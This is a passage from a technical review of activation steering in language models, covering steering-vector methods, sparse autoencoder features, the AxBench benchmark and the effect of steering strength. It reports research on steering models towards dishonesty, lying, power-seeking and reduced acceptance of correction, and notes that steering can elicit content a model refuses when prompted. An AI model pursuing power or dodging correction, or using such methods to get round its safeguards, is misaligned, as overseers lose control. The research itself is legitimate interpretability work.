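where the bars are averages within each group. A property that is equally common in both groups drops out, but any other property stays in the vector. If 70% of the polite prompts are long and only 30% of the impolite ones, the politeness vector contains 0.4 of the direction for length, and collecting more prompts of the same kind won't remove it. This entanglement comes from the choice of examples and would occur even if all the concept directions were perpendicular.

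Other methods compute the vector differently from the same labelled activations. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) compares five methods: difference in means, principal component analysis, linear regression, logistic regression and a more elaborate fifth. Principal component analysis takes the direction in which the activations vary most. That direction could point either way, so researchers choose the sign that correlates positively with the labels. Linear and logistic regression fit a formula that predicts the label from the activation, and the formula's weights serve as the vector.

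### Recursive Feature Machines

Linear regression can miss a concept that depends nonlinearly on the activation. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a nonlinear predictor, the Recursive Feature Machine, and extracts a direction from it. The method needs as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept.

The method repeats two steps at each layer. The first fits a predictor $f$ that judges a new activation $x$ by its similarity to the training activations $x^{(i)}$:

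$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-D(x,\,x^{(i)})/L}, \qquad D(x,z)^2 = (x-z)^\top M (x-z)$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ make the predictions match the labels, and $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with the distance $D$. The matrix $M$ determines how much a difference in each direction counts. It starts as the identity matrix, so at first all directions count equally.

The second step computes the gradient $\nabla f$ at each of the $n$ training activations, which lists how much the prediction changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. It then replaces $M$ with an average over the training set, the average gradient outer product:

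$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x^{(i)})\, \nabla f(x^{(i)})^\top$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers and only the first affects the prediction. Every gradient then has the form $(g, 0)$, and $M$ has the average of $g^2$ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, two activations that differ only in the second number count as identical. After several rounds, the researcher takes the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive, as the concept vector for that layer. The gradients $(g, 0)$ and $(-g, 0)$ give the same $M$, so the researcher again uses the correlation with the labels to choose the sign.

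Beaglehole and colleagues steer a model by adding the vectors at every layer. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards concepts such as dishonesty and Shakespearean English, and combined these two by summing their vectors. They also report that earlier methods based on contrasting examples could not steer towards some of the concepts they tested.

The nonlinear predictor, a Recursive Feature Machine, did not always improve detection. On HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up statements, it was right 91.6% of the time using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 92.0% for linear regression and 92.8% for logistic regression. On a more general part of the same benchmark, it scored 82.0%, compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. Combining the layers raised its accuracy to 93.8% on the first test and 83.7% on the second.

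In February 2026, *Science* published a later version of this work, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which includes a test on 512 concepts. According to UC San Diego, newer and larger models were more steerable, and the team did not test closed commercial models. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". The claim is plausible for content that a chat model refuses to write when asked, but for ordinary topics, the comparison with prompting described below is less favourable to steering.

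"Universal" refers to the range of concepts, so a vector may still change concepts other than its own. The gradients are those of the predictor, so they measure how the predicted label responds to the activation and contain no information about how the language model's output responds.

### Training a direction on its output

Wu and Arora (2025) train a direction for its effect on the text. Their method, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), needs instructions paired with responses that contain the concept. It leaves the language model's weights alone and learns a single direction $w$ that both detects the concept and steers towards it. The detection score for token $i$ is

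$$\Psi(h_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i)$$

During training, the method adds $w$ to every activation, in proportion to the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text:

$$h_i' = h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Psi(h_j)\right) w$$

It then adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P'(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} \Psi(h_i)$$

$P'$ is the probability that the steered model gives to each token $y_t$ of the example response to instruction $x$. The first term is small when the steered model is likely to produce that response. The second term pushes the detection score towards zero on all but a few tokens, which keeps $w$ usable as a detector.

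Difference in means needs one run of the model per example, while ReFT-r1 needs repeated forward and backward passes for each concept. The ReFT-r1 vector also captures anything that makes the example responses more probable. If the responses about baseball are all short and cheerful, the baseball vector can encode brevity and cheerfulness as well as baseball.

### Choosing a feature from a dictionary

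An SAE supplies thousands of candidate directions, one for each feature. To choose one, researchers usually look for a feature whose label matches the concept they want to steer towards. A language model writes each label by reading texts on which the feature is active and briefly describing what they have in common. The website Neuronpedia publishes these labels for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

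With labelled examples, a researcher can instead choose the feature whose activity best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Both methods select features by the inputs that activate them. A researcher can also select features by their effect on the output, either by steering with many features and reading the results or by calculating an estimate that takes less compute. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed one such estimate, the output score, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses it as a proxy for how well a feature steers.

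### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu and Arora released AxBench, a benchmark that compares these methods on the same concepts. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the Neuronpedia descriptions. This choice should favour SAEs, since every concept on the list is already the label of an SAE feature.

The first of AxBench's two tasks is detection, in which a method scores texts for the presence of a concept. AxBench measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

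The second task is steering. The model answers ten everyday instructions per concept, such as a request for a recipe, and has to work the concept into its answers. Five instructions serve to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model acting as judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for presence of the concept ($s_c$), following the instruction ($s_i$) and fluency ($s_f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

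$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give two examples. With an alcohol feature turned up, a model asked to say "good evening" in French answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a China feature turned up, a model recommended sights in Beijing to someone asking about Montgomery, Alabama, and scored zero overall because it ignored the instruction.

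AxBench counts the warning about alcohol as a success, even though it was irrelevant to the question. The benchmark therefore measures control under the mild condition that the model still answers the question in readable language. It does not test specificity, because the task requires inserting a concept where it does not belong.

Averaged over the models and layers, the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
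|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by activation | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.652 | 0.105 |
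| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second. Among the fine-tuning methods, LoRA trains small additions to the weights, while LoReFT trains an edit to the activations that varies with the input, which makes it more flexible than adding a single vector. Prompting ranked first because of its results on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 against about 0.77 for LoReFT. The two scored about the same on the 2B model.

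Wu and Arora's conclusion that even simple baselines outperform SAEs holds for prompting and difference in means, but SAE features steered better than the other simple methods: principal component analysis, the linear probe (a predictor like those in regression) and linear artificial tomography (which finds the main axis of differences between pairs of activations). The gap between SAEs and difference in means was also small compared with the gap between either of them and ReFT-r1.

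Training on example responses does not fully explain ReFT-r1's success, because the supervised steering vector is also trained on them and came last. Unlike ReFT-r1, the supervised vector has no link to a detection score.

### Why detecting a concept is not the same as producing it

In AxBench, the linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. Similarly, choosing SAE features by their activity on labelled examples, rather than by the features' own labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

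One reason is that a good detector has to cancel distractions, and its weights include whatever is useful for cancelling them. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, $h_1 = c + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $c$ is the amount of the concept and $n$ is something unrelated, such as the length of the text. The perfect detector is

$$(1, -1) \cdot (h_1, h_2) = (c + n) - n = c$$

But when the concept increases, the activation moves along $(1, 0)$. Steering along the detector's weights $(1, -1)$ would also lower $h_2$, which normally falls only when the text is shorter. Jørgensen and Hansen trace this point to 2014 brain-imaging work by Stefan Haufe and colleagues. For the same reason, steering with an SAE uses the decoder's direction $d_i$, which adds the feature to the activation, rather than the encoder weights $w_i$, which detect it.

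The decoder's direction may still fail to produce the concept, because a model can use separate mechanisms to recognise something in a text and to write about it. For example, a feature that is active on requests for dangerous instructions might trigger refusals. Turning it up would then produce more refusals and no dangerous instructions, even though the label "dangerous instructions" would fit every text that activates it. Later layers may also respond only weakly to a direction that earlier layers use.

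A feature's effect can also differ from its label in ways that are hard to guess. Jørgensen and Hansen asked a model to draw a house in text characters while turning up a feature labelled "training", and the drawing filled up with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. A feature labelled "Spain" led the model to write a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both answers zero points for the concept, which seems too low for the Spanish comment at least. Jørgensen and Hansen list such cases as failures of AxBench.

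### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it used poor labels. In May 2026 they reported steering scores for Gemma-2-9B that were close to AxBench's figure for LoRA and well above difference in means. They kept AxBench's instructions and scoring rule but changed much else.

Their concepts were tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites from which they used eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law. They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, using a version of the F1 score that does not depend on how common the tag is. F1 is high only if a feature is active on most posts with the tag and on few others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They also used sparser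 SAEs, with about ten active features per token, and worked at layers 17 and 32, whereas AxBench had used layers 20 and 31. They set the steering strength separately for each feature and describe this as a difference from AxBench, although Wu and Arora report choosing a strength for each concept too.

Prompting was still ahead in the overall score. For presence of the concept alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed.

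The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on theirs. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, presumably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatically generated labels, and LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too.

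The two papers also answer different questions. AxBench starts with a concept and tests the feature that is supposed to match it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the whole dictionary and keep the pairs that match best. Their result shows that some features in a dictionary steer well and can be found with labelled data, but a particular concept may not be among the 50. When they tried a second model, Llama-3.1-8B with a public set of SAEs, steering did not work well.

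In further tests, Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference. Their selected features steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from choosing better features, not just better labels. Removing the output score reduced performance only modestly, which surprised them because a feature that predicts a tag won't necessarily produce its topic. In their data, how closely a feature matched human labels predicted its effect fairly well. AxBench had found no such benefit from choosing features by activation, but the experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results disagree.

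Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage of the subject model" and do not recommend it for products. They think it is useful mainly in research, where a change in the output can confirm what a feature represents.

### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Even a good label applies only to a feature in one dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Training starts from random values, so two runs can settle on different dictionaries of about equal quality. Jørgensen and Hansen cite this result as a reason not to treat any dictionary as a complete list of features.

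The runs may split the same material into different features. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) gives the example of "Einstein", which an SAE may represent through a combination of features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Another dictionary might have a single feature for Einstein. A user of the first dictionary would have to turn up three features to steer towards Einstein, each of which also applies to other people.

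Features from an unstable dictionary can still steer the model. But the instability weakens the claim that a feature is one of the model's own variables, since those should not depend on the random initialization of a second network. Researchers also have to work out labels and steering strengths again for each new dictionary.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) try to remove the ambiguity by training on differences between texts. Their example is a pair of product descriptions, one of a pretty, pink, round, matte frame and the other of an ugly, grey, round, metallic frame. Three concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same. Training doesn't require anyone to specify which concepts changed or how many.

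The method runs the language model on both texts and subtracts one activation from the other, using the last token after the final layer. If activations are linear in the concepts, so that $z = Ac$, the unchanged concepts cancel:

$$\delta^z = \tilde z - z = A(\tilde c - c) = A_V\, \delta^c_V$$

$V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs, and the columns of $A_V$ are their directions. An encoder $r$ and a decoder $q$ then learn to rebuild the differences while using few units:

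$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^z - q(r(\delta^z))\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\delta^z)\|_0 \le \beta$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero units. The usual training methods do not work well with this count, so the experiments limit the sum of the units' absolute values instead.

The guarantee is that each column of the decoder is the direction of exactly one concept in $V$, apart from its order and scale. A researcher can add each column to the activations in turn and read the output to learn which concept it steers. Four conditions have to hold, besides setting $\beta$ to the true average number of changes:

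1. The activations are linear in the concepts.
2. The directions in $A_V$ are linearly independent, so there can't be more changing concepts than numbers in an activation.
3. The changes in the data span all the concepts in $V$.
4. The pairs are diverse. For every concept, the pairs that leave it alone must between them change all the others, and the sizes of the changes must vary continuously.

The method can't separate concepts that always change together. If politeness and formality are the only two concepts, for example, the data must include some pairs that change only politeness and some that change only formality.

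Sparsity then picks out the true concepts. Suppose a pair changes politeness by 3 and leaves formality unchanged, so the true description of the change is $(3, 0)$. A model that had learned the sum and the difference of the two concepts would represent the same change as $(3, 3)$, with two active units instead of one. The mixed description is sparser only when politeness and formality change by exactly the same amount, which has probability zero if the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

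Joshi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They measured identifiability with the mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every learned unit matches one labelled concept perfectly. On lists of single words that differ in language or gender, the method scored about 0.9 on Gemma, compared with about 0.86 for Gemma Scope. Its advantage was largest when two concepts were correlated, at 0.90 against 0.58. A steering vector from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects.

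The new method's advantage shrank on real text. It scored 0.62 on refusal, against 0.61 for Gemma Scope, and 0.71 on a dataset of sycophantic answers, against 0.63. A linear probe with access to the labels did better on all four real datasets, reaching 0.90 on refusal and 1.00 on sycophancy. On a dataset of short biographies, the new method scored 0.82, but its results still varied between runs, with a spread of 0.21.

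One result fits poorly with the argument for identifiability. When Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder more units than there were changing concepts, the correlation score fell substantially, but steering accuracy, measured as the cosine between the predicted and actual change in the activation, rose. They take this as a reason to use larger dictionaries, which they need anyway because nobody knows the number of concepts in real text. The result also suggests that good steering, at least by this measure, doesn't require the property that the theorem guarantees. However, the cosine is weak evidence about the text that a steered model writes.

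One experiment tested generated text. It added the decoder column that correlated best with the gender labels in the biographies while Gemma continued sentences about professions such as chief executive. The text switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with a Gemma Scope feature. However, choosing the column required labels, and the lower strength is an advantage only if the two vectors are on the same scale.

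They also propose pairing sentences from Wikipedia as an easy way to get data. Two such sentences could differ in almost everything, and across all of Wikipedia the number of concepts that vary could easily exceed the number of dimensions, which would violate the second condition.

### Causal differentiating concepts

Goyal and colleagues look only for the concepts that determine a particular behaviour. In their running example, a language model predicts from short biographies whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, whatever their gender. For middle-income occupations, it predicts yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-income occupations, men in middle-income occupations, women in middle-income occupations, and low-income occupations.

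A concept differentiates two classes if changing it is necessary and sufficient to move from one to the other. More exactly, swapping its value between two examples must sometimes change the class, and swapping any other single concept must never do so. For example, gender differentiates middle-income men from middle-income women, and occupation differentiates high from low incomes.

The method starts with prompts sorted by how the model behaved, with no labels for the concepts. It trains a small encoder on the model's final layer to output a few numbers that predict the class of behaviour. The training also requires that each pair of classes has examples whose outputs differ in only one number. Each number is then guaranteed to match one true concept, up to order and scale. This guarantee assumes that the log-probabilities of the classes are linear in the concepts, up to a normalising constant,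 and that every concept distinguishes some pair of classes on its own.

The tests used three kinds of data. On synthetic data with two or three hidden factors, the mean correlation coefficient was between 0.89 and 0.99. On real biographies with simulated answers to the salary question, it was 0.85 for DistilBERT, 0.79 for Qwen-7B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B. A separate score for disentanglement, which is 1 when each learned number captures at most one concept, was 0.86 for Llama. The best pair of features from public SAEs with 32,000 features scored 0.76, even when chosen using the true concepts. Goyal and colleagues point out that this comparison is limited because those SAEs weren't trained to predict the behaviour. They also built the simulated answers to satisfy their assumptions, so these tests show that the method works when the assumptions hold.

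The third test, on Llama's real refusals, is closer to the intended use. The encoder placed harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts along two axes, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. They had no true values to compare with, so they judged the result by inspecting a plot.

They leave steering to future work. Their encoder turns activations into concepts but has no matching decoder to turn a change of concept back into a change of activation. Joshi and colleagues note that the method cannot extract steering vectors for this use. Adding the encoder's weights to the activations would have the same problem as the linear probe in AxBench.

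## How a lever is applied: operation, place, timing and strength

To apply a direction or feature, researchers choose an operation, a layer, the token positions or image patches to change, a strength and, if the model generates images, the timesteps. A poor choice can make a good direction or feature look useless, or make the model repeat one word instead of giving a readable answer.

### Five operations

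Addition, $h' = h + a\,v$, shifts every activation by the same amount. Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value $c$ by adding $(c - f_i(h))\,d_i$, so the size of the shift depends on the feature's current value.

Projection removes a concept by subtracting everything the activation has along its direction. If $v$ has length one,

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Rotation turns the activation towards a concept without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (2025) does this within a plane spanned by two perpendicular directions of length one, $b_1$ and $b_2$. If $h_P$ is the part of the activation that lies in the plane and $\theta$ is the chosen angle,

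$$h' = h - h_P + \|h_P\|\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

Replacement discards the activation and puts another in its place, usually one that the model computed on a different input.

Suppose an activation is $h = (2, 1)$ and the concept's direction is $v = (1, 0)$. The activation then contains 2 units of the concept and 1 unit of something else. The table shows the result of applying each operation to this activation and to a second one, $(4, 1)$, which contains more of the concept. Here, the feature's value is assumed to be the activation's first number.

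| Operation | Result for (2, 1) | Result for (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add $3v$ | (5, 1) | (7, 1) |
| Clamp the concept to 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Project $v$ out | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Rotate onto $v$ | (2.24, 0) | (4.12, 0) |
| Replace with (6, 2) from another input | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |

Addition preserves the difference between the two inputs, while clamping erases it. Clamping to 3 also lowers the concept's value in the second input. Projection has the same effect here as clamping to zero. With a real SAE, projection and clamping to zero differ, because clamping one feature to zero removes only that feature's contribution, and other features with overlapping directions can leave some of $v$ behind.

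*Angular Steering* presents rotation as a generalisation of addition and projection that limits interference, since it leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. But inside the plane, increasing the concept's component reduces the component along the second direction, which fell from 1 to 0 in the example. The claim therefore holds only if the second direction doesn't matter.

Adding a large multiple of $v$ also weakens every other concept in the activation, including those exactly perpendicular to $v$, because each layer of a language model rescales an activation to a standard length before using it. For example, adding $3v$ to $(2, 1)$ gives $(5, 1)$, which leaves the second number unchanged. Rescaling to length one turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0.89, 0.45)$ and $(5, 1)$ into $(0.98, 0.20)$, so the next layer receives less than half as much of the second number. *A Geometric Account of Activation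 Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared six methods that treat length differently. The angle explained the effect on meaning, but the length could determine whether the model remained usable under strong steering, so keeping the length constant is not always best.

### Layers, positions and timesteps

When a model is steered at an early layer, many later layers can still develop or dilute the concept, whereas steering at a late layer acts almost directly on the next word. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that steering at middle and late layers favoured words closer in meaning to the concept than steering at early layers did. Beaglehole and colleagues avoid choosing a layer by adding a vector at every one, but the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

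Researchers often steer at the layer where examples with and without the concept are easiest to tell apart. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this criterion to choose layer 10 of a small Llama model and layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini. But how easily a concept can be detected is a poor guide to how well it can be steered. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared 50 behaviours at a single layer and found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector steered (a correlation of −0.045).

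In a text model, a researcher can apply the change at every token of the prompt, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues do, or only at the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. Raval and colleagues apply it at the last token again for each word the model writes. The model then reads the words it wrote under steering, so the effect of even a modest change can build up over a long answer.

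In images, the positions are patches. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, use a segmentation model to outline an object, such as a dress, and steer only inside the outline. For patch $p$ at timestep $t$,

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

The mask $M_p$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and $\hat u$ is a unit vector in the feature's direction. $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at timestep $t$, so $\rho = 0.15$ means the push is 15% as long as a typical activation. Patches exchange information in later layers, so the push may also affect patches outside the outline.

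Xu and colleagues apply the same relative strength $\rho$ at every timestep, but it may not have the same effect each time. Kong and colleagues found that switching off a unit changed their images far more at early timesteps than at late ones. Their method instead injects each concept at the timestep that matches its level of detail.

### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones if it is always on. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues published in 2025, checks the activation first and steers only if it meets a condition. In its simplest form,

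$$h' = \begin{cases} h + a\,v & \text{if } c \cdot h > \tau \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a direction that detects the condition and $\tau$ is a threshold. The documentation of Vauban, a software package for steering, describes a version that uses the same direction to detect and to steer. It also describes a variant, AdaSteer, with a separate direction for each, because the last token of an instruction might be the best place to detect harm and a later token the best place to trigger a refusal.

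Using separate directions for detection and steering makes sense given the AxBench results, in which good detectors were often poor at steering. Those results also suggest that checking the condition is easier than steering. A condition can protect unrelated inputs as far as the detector is accurate, but on inputs that meet the condition, the vector has the same side effects as it would without one.

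### How the effect grows with strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain the effect of strength with a simplified, perfectly trained language model. In that model, steering with a difference in means changes the probability of each possible next token $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

$$p_a(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{a M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{a M(z')}}$$

$M(z)$ measures how strongly a token $z$ is associated with the concept. It is the token's average log-probability after texts with the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts without it. As the steering strength increases, a token becomes more likely while its $M$ is above the average across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average also increases with the strength and eventually exceeds the $M$ of most tokens, so their probabilities rise, peak and then fall. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming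 more likely.

For example, a model might have three possible next words and a vector for joy, with $M = 0$ for "the", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| Strength | "the" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 10% to 57% and then levels off near 100%. Strength 6 scores best on the usual measure of control, but at that setting the model outputs "ecstatic" almost every time, so it rarely produces the ordinary words that a sentence needs.

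Even in this small model, one strength doesn't suit all prompts. The probability of "happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.25. If the prompt were about a birthday party and the probabilities started at 50%, 30% and 20%, "happy" would peak at a strength of about 0.46, and a strength of 2.25 would raise "ecstatic" to 84%.

The same theory predicts the cost to the model's predictions of ordinary text. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text, and for small strengths it rises by about

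$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

where the last factor is the variance of $M$ over the likely next tokens, averaged over prompts. Weak steering therefore costs almost nothing, and doubling the strength quadruples the cost. The formula stops working at high strengths. Once the push is much longer than the original activation, rescaling removes nearly all trace of the prompt, and the output depends only on $v$.

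Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. For each strength they sampled 32 completions of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The concept's frequency mostly followed the predicted S-shape, with some exceptions in which punctuation marks became the most likely tokens. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at high strengths. At a strength of 200, the joy vector favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The lying vector favoured "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which would do little to make a model lie convincingly.

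Steering necessarily harms a well-trained model's performance on average text, but it can still improve performance on a particular task. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on common-sense questions and school mathematics, at strengths from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy improved across a broad range of strengths, with gains that grew at first and then shrank at 0.5.

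### How coherence breaks down

Bas and Novak ran one of the widest strength sweeps, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompted answers.

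Their trait curve falls where Taimeskhanov and colleagues' curve levels off, possibly because the two were scored differently. A string of joyful words can pass when a judge checks only whether joy is present, but it would score poorly against a graded description of a joyful person.

The peak came at different strengths for different behaviours. A few formatting traits benefited from stronger steering, while most other traits declined as it increased. The paper's results conflict on which kinds of behaviour steer best. In the sweep, personas such as pirates reached higher peaks than personality traits, but in the comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas 67.1. When the vector for a vegan persona was built from more examples, steering could also be stronger before the model's answers collapsed.

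Greater strength does not make up for a weak vector. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) selected a strength for each of several datasets and found almost no relation between strength and accuracy. Accuracy was 77.1% on one dataset at a strength of 3.09, but 56.7% on another at 4.20. Strengths are also hard to compare between papers, because the same strength produces a larger push with a longer vector.

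Setting steering strength automatically can also give a poor trade-off between behaviour and coherence. Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, took a request such as "be funny", chose the SAE features and set their values. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared it with prompting on two Llama models, using 10 requests and 30 prompts for each. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, yet produced less of the requested behaviour than prompting. Asked for a story about a magical forest while steered towards creativity, the model began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". Combining Auto Steer with a prompt produced the strongest behaviour, 0.4 points higher, but coherence still fell.

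The post describes a week-long project from January 2025 that used a small model to score results, and its author calls the numbers directional rather than precise. The project didn't vary the steering strength, so it can't show whether a lower strength would have closed the gap. It is now hard to repeat because Goodfire has retired its SAE demo interface and API, according to a February 2026 notice on the company's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

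Images show the same diminishing returns. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the target is a red dress. Raising the strength $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 made the dress no redder by their measure but nearly doubled the change outside its outline.

### Why straight pushes go wrong

A model's activations occupy only a small part of the available space, and its later layers learned to work with activations from that part. This region is often curved. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

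Suppose the loop is a circle of radius 1, and two days lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. A straight path between them passes through $(0, 0)$, the point inside the circle that is farthest from it. The model never produces that activation on its own, so its training did not determine how it should respond to it. A path around the circle instead passes through $(0, 1)$, where another day lies. A straight push that goes too far causes a related problem because it ends up outside the circle on the other side.

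In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested steering along a curved path and a straight one. They asked Llama questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or a straight line between the same end points.

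When steering followed the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day. A separate score measured how much the steered answers differed from the model's unsteered ones, and a lower score meant more natural answers.

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
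|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curve did better by a factor of 2.8 on average. But both paths end at the same activation, so steering all the way from Tuesday to Friday gives the same result with either. The curve helps only at intermediate settings, which matter for adjusting a property by degrees.

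Wurgaft and colleagues ran two further experiments relevant to fine-grained control. In the first, they gave the model sequences of words generated by a walk on a 5 by 5 grid, and it learned the grid's layout from the prompt. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the horizontal position with little effect on the vertical one, and vice versa. In the second, they trained a small video model of a car climbing out of a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, but halfway along the straight path it appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place. Both experiments steered simple properties with a known order, and it is less obvious what curve would represent a property like politeness.

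### Methods that follow the curve

Fitting a curve requires labelled examples at many points along it. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labelled averages by learning which regions of activation space the model normally uses. The method reliably reached the target on all four tasks of a standard arithmetic benchmark, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only on the tasks with fewer possible answers.

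Curveball steering, Raval and colleagues' method, handles behaviours that have no obvious order. It maps activations into a space of squared or cubed combinations of their values, where a curved region can become flatter. It adds a fixed vector there, maps the result back, and restores any part of the original activation lost in the mapping. Adding the same vector in the new space shifts each activation differently in the original space.

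They compared it with difference in means on two small models. The first four rows of the table show the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that displays the behaviour. The last four show the increase in a judge's score, out of 100, for freely written answers.

| Target | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
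|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
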